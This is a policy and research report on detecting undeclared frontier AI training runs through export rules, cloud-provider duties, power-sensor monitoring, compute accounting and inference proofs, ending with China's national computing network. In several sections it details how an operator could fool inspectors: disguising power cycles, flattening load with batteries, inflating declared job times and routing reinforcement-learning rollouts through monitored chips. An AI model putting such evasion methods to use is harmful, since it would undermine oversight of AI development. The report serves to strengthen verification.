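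The rule also requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. A customer's Singapore address would therefore not excuse a provider that ignored signs of a Chinese parent company.

Companies that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applying would disclose the customer to the government, which no rule required Nscale to do in 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau also makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier rentals, so providers may have to defend deals they thought were lawful.

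The rule applies based on who the customer is and how much computing power it can use, so it is poorly suited to finding training runs. A Chinese company that only serves a finished model on 1,000 H100s would exceed the limit, but this part of the rule would not cover an American or Indian company training a frontier model on 100,000 H100s.

The bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose posts or products for users, because it considers them less of a threat. ByteDance and Tencent both run very large ones. Since many such systems now resemble chatbots, a provider would have trouble telling from chip readings or network traffic whether a customer was using exempt capacity for recommendations.

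The Remote Access Security Act would give the department firmer powers by letting it license and penalise remote access itself, whereas the November rule attaches conditions to the supply of chips. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it was still pending in mid-November. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, warns in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

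Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity before the rules tightened, according to a Reuters account based on three unnamed people and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

### Europe, California and China

In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model, not the cloud company that rents out the chips. The developer must notify the Commission and state in its technical documentation how much computing the training used and how long it took. The cloud company has no matching duty, so the Commission has no second set of figures to compare with the developer's.

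California's SB 53 likewise regulates developers. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it meant to train one. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and the legislature left those duties out of SB 53.

China requires more of its cloud companies, but for other reasons. Under its Cybersecurity Law, network operators must verify users' real identities, keep network logs for at least six months and assist police and security services. Chinese authorities can therefore demand a lot of information about a tenant they already suspect. But the size of a training run triggers none of these duties, and a network log need not show which chips trained which model.

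Model registration comes later in a model's life. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. They exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer could train a model for internal use without filing anything.

### What a provider may keep to itself

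Cloud providers are most clearly free to stay silent by law when an American company rents an American cloud to train a frontier model. California may require the developer to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, but no federal or Californian rule on frontier AI requires the provider to report the run, even if its engineers are certain what the job is. The same is broadly true for a European customer using a European data centre.

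A provider that suspects a customer of hiding a training run could take a bigger risk by reporting it than by staying silent. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids American companies that offer computing to the public from volunteering customer records to the government. It makes exceptions, such as when the customer consents or someone's life is in danger, but an undeclared training run would rarely fit them. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies the "legal clarity" they need to report (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). Reporting would still be voluntary, and a provider that reported a customer might lose business worth more than $100 million.

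A government that already suspects a hidden training run can use a subpoena or warrant to compel a provider to hand over its records, but only if it knows which provider to ask and the provider still has them. No general American law requires cloud companies to keep their scheduling or network logs, so an investigator who asks a year after the run may find only the contract and invoices.

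## What outside power sensors can detect

An investigator who obtains a provider's logs still has to trust them. The chips' electricity use is harder to falsify. If the investigator clamps a sensor around a power cable, the provider can change the readings only by changing the chips' workload or the electrical equipment between the chips and the sensor.

Three studies from autumn 2026 tested this idea, two with a probe on a single chip and one with a simulated meter on a whole building. All assume that the inspector owns the sensor and that the operator can't tamper with it. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that this would require physical access to the machines, probably continuous on-site monitoring, and dedicated regulation.

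### Why training shows in the power supply

In ordinary training, all the chips compute and then exchange data once a second, which causes very large swings in power draw in a big run. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while it computes and 7 while it exchanges data. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that because the chips stay in step, these sudden changes pass through the building's distribution units and substation to its grid connection.

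Grid companies have already recorded such cycles. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, an American electricity company, in which data-centre power rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. Dominion at first mistook the cycle for an instability in the grid. It measured from the grid side, so it didn't need sensors inside the data centres. But the measurements don't establish that the cycling workload was training.

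According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a job spread over several campuses produces the same cycle in power demand at each. A grid company could therefore, in principle, match these cycles to identify campuses working on the same run. Low-communication training would make the cycles match less closely.

### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, of which 510 captured training, 170 captured inference and 250 captured other work or an idle chip. The training and inference recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

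A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models not used to build it. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time. The inspector could use a slower instrument, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second. The easiest part of training to recognise was the update of the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less current than during the heavy arithmetic before it.

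The researchers then disguised training in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained with examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and 48% to 88% under the fourth, fine-tuning only a small set of added weights. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in current during the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

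Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported slowdowns. If a frontier run slowed by as much, completing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take 51,000 to 121,000 H100s instead of 37,000. This estimate is rough because the tests involved fine-tuning on one chip.

The inference recordings also cover only a limited part of what a cloud does. They include models processing prompts but not generating answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's time.

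### Comparing power with declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss a kind of training it has never seen. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a detector that needs no examples of training. The inspector records the chip's supply current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, and later treats any current that looks different as suspicious.

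Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts and writing text, plus idle periods. The detector scored each five-second window by how much it differed from recordings of that work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of a second set of recordings of the declared work stayed below.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 bursts of training, each five seconds to four minutes long, hidden within declared inference. The typical delay was three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of the bursts began.

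The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest operation. That is good for one chip, but at the same rate a million chips would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to judge many chips together. The rate is also uncertain for busy chips, because less than half an hour of that time was inference and the rest was idle.

The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. If the inspector forgets to record a declared activity, the mistake soon becomes obvious. When idle time was missing from the reference, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of genuine idle time.

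A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the detector can then fail unnoticed. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is making the recordings that set the threshold, the training raises the threshold. When training made up about 5% of those recordings, the detector completely missed the best-hidden run and raised no extra false alarms. A simple check with undisguised training did not reveal the fault, because the detector still flagged over 99% of it. Kimpson compares this to inspecting nuclear warheads, where the hard part is showing that the reference warhead is genuine.

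Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings and repeat them on several days. In a rougher version of the test, a reference recorded on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

This might be practical at a site that serves a few known models. It would be much harder in a commercial cloud, where customers constantly bring new programs and each would need a reference recording. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, since the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

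Still, there is good reason to make recordings on the operator's own chips, because a detector that does well in one laboratory may fail on other machines. Kimpson applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to the new recordings, which came from the same type of GPU. One classified all the prompt reading as training. The other accepted almost all of it but missed every window of the best-hidden training run. An inspector would have no warning of which error to expect.

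### One meter for a whole building

Attaching a probe to every chip at a large site would be an enormous job. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues studied whether a single meter on a building's power supply could replace the probes. The meter would have to rely on a different trace, the once-a-second cycle in power use that becomes large when thousands of chips pause together. A chip working alone has no other chips to wait for, so the cycle hardly appears, and on one A100 it changed the power by only about 0.4%.

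The researchers had no measurements from a real building, so they simulated one. A main job received 90% of the AI power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the other 10%. The main job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half. The detector had to classify the main job as training or inference from five minutes of meter readings.

A run's cycle drifts, for example when one slow machine delays all the others, so a test that looks for a fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts the readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then finds the path from piece to piece with the highest score:

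score = average of (strength of the frequency − size of its jump since the previous piece)

A real cycle scores well because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Inference also occasionally produces strong frequencies, but they change abruptly, which lowers the score.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the inference windows. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. When the meter averaged over one second, detection fell to 32%, because each reading then covered about one full cycle. Some instruments already on the grid are fast enough. The ones Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe report 30 or 60 times a second.

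The simulated cycles may cover too narrow a range of frequencies. They repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, and the tracker searches only from 0.3 to 1.7. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes training steps of one to ten seconds as representative, so a run with steps longer than about 3.3 seconds would fall outside the search. An inspector could search lower frequencies but would have to analyze the recording in longer pieces.

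On the other hand, the simulated power drops by only about 30% during each data exchange, compared with 80% in *EasyRider*, and a deeper drop should be easier to detect. The model of training power comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu could compare it with public power records only in general terms, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference power themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. The 96% figure is therefore a promising prediction that hasn't yet been tested at a real site.

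### What hiding from the meter costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the cycle, at 46 settings in all. The tracker caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Irregular pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute windows, and at that setting the training took 159% longer. Only extreme variation in the work done per step was effective. One form hid 55% of the windows and another hid 73%, without reducing the number of examples the chips processed per second.

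An inspector can watch for much longer than five minutes, though. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest building, so the researchers combined the windows into one test. For each window they calculated p, the share of harmless windows that score at least as high, and converted it into a measure of evidence:

evidence = 1 / (2 × √p)

The test multiplies these values together as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that looks more like training than 99% of harmless ones has a value of 5, so five in a row would trigger the alarm. An average harmless window has a value of about 0.7, which lowers the product.

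This test caught every run under the first form of variation within six hours. Under the second, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day, and it raised an alarm on only 3 of 2,000 harmless days. But almost all of the runs that went undetected for a day would probably never have been caught, because the evidence against them did not grow on average. Detection also depended on a run's pace, so an operator that chose the pace carefully might escape more than 13% of the time.

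The cost of this disguise is that the model learns less from each example. The benefit of a larger batch of B examples levels off, roughly as:

progress per step = B / (B + B_noise)

Here progress is a fraction of the maximum possible in one step, and B_noise is the batch size that achieves half that maximum. Steps with very large batches therefore waste much of their computation. In tests on a 30-million-parameter model, the form that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more computation to train the model equally well, or 81% more after the researchers tuned both methods. The other form needed 267% more.

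If those figures held at 10^26 FLOP, a run would need 71,000 to 136,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 37,000. The extra chips would cost $110 million to $640 million at the rental prices used earlier. This might deter a small developer, but a company with Anthropic's end-2025 capacity would give up 6% to 11% of its chips instead of 3%. The larger run would also leave more traces elsewhere, such as inventories and electricity bills. Nobody has tested whether the percentages hold for large models, and the experiment's model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

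### When the run is a small part of the building

The simulated main job uses nine-tenths of the AI power. In a commercial cloud, a hidden run could be a much smaller share of the site. A 10^26 FLOP run would have occupied about 8% of the New Carlisle campus at the end of 2025, and a 10^25 FLOP run less than 1%.

Kimpson and colleagues lowered the main run's share of the power to as little as 20%, and the tracker still flagged every run. But they gave the freed power to the eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, not to inference. Each of those jobs had 10% of the power instead of 1.25%, and a much stronger cycle of its own, so the tracker may have been reacting to them. In a separate test, other detectors caught every training run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. Neither test covers a run that takes 8% of the power in a building that otherwise serves chatbots.

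A rough calculation suggests that such a run might still be visible. When many copies of a model serve users independently, their variations in power partly cancel out, so the total variation grows only with the square root of the number of copies. If 433,000 chips at New Carlisle served models in groups of 32, and each group's power typically strayed from its average by 40% of its peak, as in the simulation, their combined power would typically stray by about the peak power of 1,500 chips. A training run on the other 37,000 chips, with a 30% drop in every step, would swing by the peak power of 11,100 chips. A run on 3,700 chips would swing by the peak power of only 1,110, though the tracker might still find it because it looks at one narrow frequency at a time.

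The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. In Ko and Zhu's simulations of the electricity grid, small variations in AI workloads sometimes added up instead of cancelling out. Busy periods also affect many copies of a chatbot at once, but mostly over minutes or hours, which is too slow to resemble training.

Openly declared training would make a hidden run harder to detect than inference would. If a provider trains several models in the same building, the meter will show several power cycles, and the tracker can't identify which belong to declared jobs. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines how jobs under a shared power limit slow one another down, which could synchronize their cycles. An inspector might then mistake several small runs for one large one.

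Nor does the cycle show how much computing a run has done. Total energy seems the natural measure, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work it would leave undetected. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the difference on something else:

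hidden operations ≤ (most energy the declared work could explain − energy it really used) / energy per hidden operation

In the worst case, hidden work on an A100 could equal 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 if the inspector could also re-run the declared work, observe the chip's clock, and assume the hidden work was of a certain realistic kind. No deployable method yet lets an inspector observe the clock, and nobody has extended the calculation from one chip to a building. If 0.059 did apply to a million H100s, an operator could still hide four runs of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days.

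Placing meters closer to the chips would help more than refining the calculation. A large run needs many neighbouring machines, so it would probably fill whole rows or halls. A meter on one of those rows would record mostly the hidden run, much as in the simulation. But the inspector would need many more meters and access to parts of the building that the provider may not want outsiders to enter.

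### Other cycles and smoothed power

Some harmless work has a training-like cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that don't train a model, including a service that receives requests at regular intervals and a repeating program unrelated to AI. Their detectors labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. The researchers expect that offline inference, which is common in Alibaba's shared cluster, could cause the same error.

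Electrical equipment can also add cycles. An A100's power controller produces one every two to three seconds when its load varies, though the cycles from many separate chips should partly cancel out. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report an oscillation of almost 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours, which a data-centre owner traced to its backup power units. That is too fast for the tracker to misclassify as training. An inspector could keep a list of each building's known cycles, but would need access to the equipment to compile it, and a training run that matched a listed frequency might go unnoticed.

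Some providers already smooth their power swings, and grid companies have also begun to limit them. Southern Company, an American utility, caps the variation in a large site's power at 10 megawatts for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that a run on 100,000 H100s would produce swings of about 25 megawatts at its main frequency. Its operator would have to smooth them to stay under the cap. A run on 37,000 would produce swings of about 9 megawatts and probably wouldn't need smoothing.

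Partly smoothing the power draw would not prevent detection. In the building simulation, removing half of the power swing near the cycle's frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more lowered it to between 45% and 63% in the worst cases.

Batteries can go further. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that charges a battery when a rack's power drops and discharges it when the power rises. With it, a sudden 80% drop reached equipment further up the supply as a gradual change over tens of seconds. The training software doesn't have to change and the job runs at full speed. An operator would have an innocent reason to install such batteries, and with enough storage it could avoid the 93% to 267% in extra computing, paying instead for the batteries, their wear and the energy lost in charging.

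Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load. They suggest putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. This is simple if the batteries serve a whole building or row. If the batteries sit inside the racks, the meters must too, and a site with 470,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would need about 6,500 meters.

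## Accounting for every chip-hour when the provider is the suspect

In compute accounting, an inspector works out how much computing a provider's chips could have done, subtracts the work the provider can explain, and investigates the rest. The inspector starts from the chips' total capacity because a power meter can't show whether the provider has declared all the training in a building.

### From a chip count to an unexplained remainder

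The inspector first counts the chips. Serial numbers and site visits would help, and Baker and colleagues also suggest tracing each chip's chain of custody, auditing finances and getting information from data-centre suppliers. If the inspector misses a chip at this stage, it never enters the accounts, however careful the later steps are.

The available chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. A fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, supplies about 2.57 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours, or 3.1% of that total.

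The provider then lists its jobs, with the chips and hours that each one used. The inspector picks some at random and checks that they happened as described, and does the same for chips that the provider reports as idle. The remainder is:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared jobs that pass − idle time that passes

The inspector treats this remainder as possible hidden work until the provider explains it.

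A provider can hide the chip-hours used for a secret run by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. Suppose it openly trains one model with 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation but declares 15%. It would report 187 million chip-hours instead of 80 million, and the extra 107 million would be enough for a second run of the same size. The records would then assign every chip-hour to a real, declared job. To catch this, the inspector has to estimate how fast the declared job could have run on those machines, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Repeated calculations cause a similar problem, because the result of a job doesn't show how many times the chips computed it.

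### Dean and Larsen's proposed accounts

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen described how AI companies could keep accounts of this kind. A company would log every workload in a database, recording its GPU-hours, the type of GPU, the time, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
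| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens and usually a transcript | Whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Internal key | Model, tokens and usually a transcript | Whether the data feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and usually a transcript | The workloads it monitors |

An auditor could use the last column to trace a reinforcement-learning rollout to the training that used it. The transcripts are incomplete because some customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data.

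Next, the company expresses the different chips in a common unit. It then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the work by whether it helps make models more capable. A project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline.

The company also estimates its idle computing, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. In Dean and Larsen's example, this is 7%. In a fleet like Anthropic's, that would be 83,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. An auditor who accepted the estimate without checking it could miss the whole run. Power sensors would help with checking, since an idle chip draws far less power than a busy one.

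The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. Each report would include the unresolved discrepancies, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company does not count as capabilities research. The descriptions would cover a random sample, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a mislabelled project takes up a share m of that category, the chance that it appears at least once is:

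chance = 1 − (1 − m)^30

In Dean and Larsen's second example, a company that has slowed down uses 11% of its computing for this kind of harmless research. In a fleet like Anthropic's, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would make up 28% of that category and would almost certainly appear in the sample. A run of 10^25 FLOP would have a 58% chance of appearing in any one report and a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of six. But the auditor would still have to recognise that the run's description was false, and a run that the company had recorded as customer service would not be in the sample.

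Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry about dishonest executives and about conspiracies hidden from a company's leaders. Legal penalties for misreporting would help with hidden conspiracies, they think, because the chief executive and the board would want to check the figures themselves. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

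### What Anthropic has disclosed

Some of this information is already public. In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing, along with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

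Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing a month later showed that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

Totals like these are far too coarse to expose a single run. At the rental prices used earlier, 10^26 FLOP would cost between 1.3% and 2.7% of the half-year bill and fit easily within the research budget. The filing's advantage over a voluntary report is that a company can face serious legal consequences for misleading investors. Dean and Larsen want their disclosures to move toward similar legal accountability, starting in the safety framework that California requires and later appearing in financial statements or under a dedicated law.

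Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor measures such as the allocation of computing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside research group METR, suggests how much of their work the public might see, although it examined a different question, how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. An auditor of chip-hours would see equally sensitive material. If similar terms applied, rival companies and foreign governments would have to take the auditor's word for much of the result.

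### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen's summary gives the 6% as a limit on "error" without defining the term. Their reports deal in shares of a company's computing, so the figure probably means that up to 6% of the total could be in the wrong category, such as capabilities research recorded as something else. It might also mean that 6% of the chip-hours have no good explanation, or that the capabilities share could be wrong by 6% of its own value, which for a share of 20% would be only 1.2% of the fleet. The figure is an estimate supported by argument, not measured in an audit.

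If the 6% error figure does refer to the whole fleet, an error that size could hide a large training run. Six per cent of 1.19 million H100-equivalents is about 71,000, which would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days at 35% utilisation. The table repeats the calculation for smaller errors.

| Share unexplained | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 71,400 | 5 days | 47 days | 234 days |
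| 3% | 35,700 | 9 days | 94 days | 1.3 years |
| 1% | 11,900 | 28 days | 281 days | 3.8 years |
| 0.1% | 1,190 | 281 days | 7.7 years | 38 years |

To force a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP to take more than a year, the auditor would have to get the error below about 0.8%. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the error would have to be below 0.08%.

This sum assumes that the provider could turn the whole error into one block of free chips. Real errors would be spread across thousands of jobs, with a research project put in the wrong category here and a few hours of unrecorded downtime there. The provider could gather these chip-hours into one block, but its accounts would then contain one very large false entry instead of many small ones, and an auditor who sampled jobs by size would probably pick it.

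The sum also leaves out time and other evidence. A 47-day run would span at least three of the fortnightly reports, so the company would have to repeat the deception, and the auditor could compare periods. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate capabilities research and sometimes understate it, whereas a hidden run would bias the figures in the same direction every time. The run would still produce failures and network traffic, and some staff would know about it.

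Other omissions make the estimate too favourable to the auditor. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips could finish in about 30 days. If Anthropic's fleet quadrupled during 2026, as Epoch AI thought possible, 6% of it could complete 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. The same percentage error therefore allows more hidden computing every year.

How much an error of 6% matters depends on the rule the accounts are meant to support. Dean and Larsen consider capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing. With an error of six percentage points, the company could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would weaken the rule, but the company would still have given up most of the research it would otherwise have done. Under a ban on new frontier models, by contrast, the same amount of unaccounted computing could be enough to train the forbidden model.

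Anthropic would be easier to audit than Google in one respect, because it rents most of its chips. An auditor could compare Anthropic's records with those of the companies it rents from. Google owns its fleet, so the auditor would have no rental invoices from another company to compare with Google's accounts.

Computing that the accounts don't cover is a larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. An audit of only those developers' declared machines would therefore have missed most of the places where one of them could have rented more.

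### Recomputing and proving declared inference

Serving customers would be one of the largest entries in most providers' chip-hour accounts, so a provider might try to pass off training as inference by inventing responses that its models never produced. An inspector can test for this by rerunning a declared prompt on the declared model and comparing the responses.

Exact comparison is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change later words in a response. *TOPLOC*, a method for checking inference by an untrusted provider, uses compact fingerprints of a model's internal values that stay similar when the values differ only slightly. A fingerprint for 32 tokens takes 258 bytes. In tests across several types of GPU, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Checking a response is much faster than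 generating it, but the checker needs a copy of the model, which a company or state might refuse to give a foreign inspector.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from several universities and companies. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code tied to one set of weights. It then produces a proof that a given response came from the model with those weights. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without seeing the weights.

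Proving inference takes much more GPU time than running it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. One H100 proved about 110 tokens a second, which was about 72 times slower per GPU than ordinary inference, and 94 times slower at the heaviest load. A proof for 1,024 tokens took up about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor needed 17 seconds to check it.

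An inspector doesn't need a proof of every response, though. The provider could record all its responses and then prove a random sample that the inspector chose afterwards. Proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the GPU time. If the inspector checks a share f of the responses and k of them are false, the chance of missing every false one is:

chance of missing them all = (1 − f)^k

If one in 10,000 responses is checked and 50,000 are false, the provider has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection. The FlashProve tests imply a serving speed of roughly 8,000 tokens a second per GPU, so 50,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would account for less than two GPU-hours. A provider that tried to cover a frontier run with invented responses would therefore be caught almost immediately.

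The prototype is not yet ready for this job. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, far below the length of many prompts companies now serve. The researchers have also used a computer to check proofs that the method is sound, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the checked version and the running code all match.

Neither recomputation nor a cryptographic proof shows how long the original work took or which chips did it. A provider could therefore serve genuine responses efficiently and declare that they took longer. The two FlashProve ratios suggest that ordinary inference was about 30% faster per GPU under the heaviest load. A provider that ran at the faster speed but declared the slower one would free 23% of its serving chips, and every response would still pass inspection. If 30% of a fleet like Anthropic's served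 customers, this would free about 84,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 6% error would allow. The estimate is rough and based on tests of one model, but it shows why the inspector has to check the speed of a service as well as its answers.

These methods cannot detect undeclared work. A provider could prove that every declared response was genuine while training a model on other chips. According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference. But regulators would also need a chip count and an independent measure of how much work the hardware could have done in that time.

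### Whether to check only inference

An agreement to pause all training would make the accounts much simpler, because inference with approved models would be the only work the provider could declare. But as Lui warns, inference-only verification can't support an agreement that lets some training continue.

Dean and Larsen's slowdown is an agreement of that type. In their example, a company that has slowed down uses 62% of its computing to serve customers and monitor for misuse. Checks on inference could help account for that share, but another 30% goes to research, much of which would involve training.

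An inspector could check declared training by starting from a saved copy of the model, repeating some training steps with the declared data and comparing the result with the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 370 H100s for 90 days. The inspector would have to trust those machines, and the provider would have to trust that they did not leak its model. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They also want tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, but nobody has yet developed reliable ones.

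Reinforcement learning would be hard to detect even under a complete pause. Its rollouts are genuine inference, so they can pass every check on the model and its output. A provider could generate them on monitored chips and use them to train a model on fewer chips elsewhere. The inspector would have to track where the outputs go as well as verify them. Dean and Larsen's database includes a field for whether inference feeds into training, but the company fills it in itself.

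Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence rather than relying on any one of these checks, though they think a full version of each layer could verify an agreement on its own. Three are technical. Security features in the chips could record what the chips do, network taps could be used to compare traffic with the declared jobs, and sensors could estimate the total computing while trusted machines re-run samples. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Features inside the chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but existing chips may be too insecure and need replacing. Taps and sensors could be added to chips already in use.

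Several layers would make cheating harder because the provider would have to defeat all of them at once. If two methods each missed a hidden run 20% of the time and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But the three technical layers share a weakness, because a chip missing from the inventory would have no tap or sensor, and nobody would ask for its records. For those chips, inspectors would depend mostly on people and intelligence.

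*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's overview from December, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably require states to shut down data centres, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdowns. Better accounting would let states turn some of those data centres back on for inference.

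## How China's national computing network is built

China's government has begun to keep a national count of AI computing to make better use of the machines, not to find hidden training runs. The count is part of the national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网), a programme to connect data centres so that a customer in one province can use chips in another. Officials often compare the network to the electricity grid. State companies, public institutions and private companies own the machines, and several overlapping platforms list, monitor or allocate some of them.

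### From eight hubs to one network

At the end of 2022, about 80% of China's data centres were in or near its biggest and richest cities, where land and power are expensive, according to 环球网's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). The west has more land and renewable energy but fewer customers.

In May 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, and three other departments published a plan for eight computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. Four hubs are in regions with many users, namely the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area in the south, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, were to handle less urgent work from across the country, such as offline analysis and backups. Each hub would concentrate its large data centres in one or two clusters. The project, called "East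 Data, West Computing" (东数西算), started in 2022, and the eight hubs now have ten clusters.

The 2021 plan mentioned AI inference but not model training. That had changed by December 2023, when five authorities issued another document on speeding up the network. In an interview reprinted in 鄂温克族自治旗人民政府's *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), the National Data Administration listed model training among the jobs that should move west, because it tolerates network delays. Share trading and self-driving cars would keep using nearby machines. The 2023 document also provided for a national system of dispatch platforms, which assign jobs to data centres, and for agreements pairing western hubs with eastern and central cities. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) gave the end of 2025 as the target for a preliminary version of the whole infrastructure.

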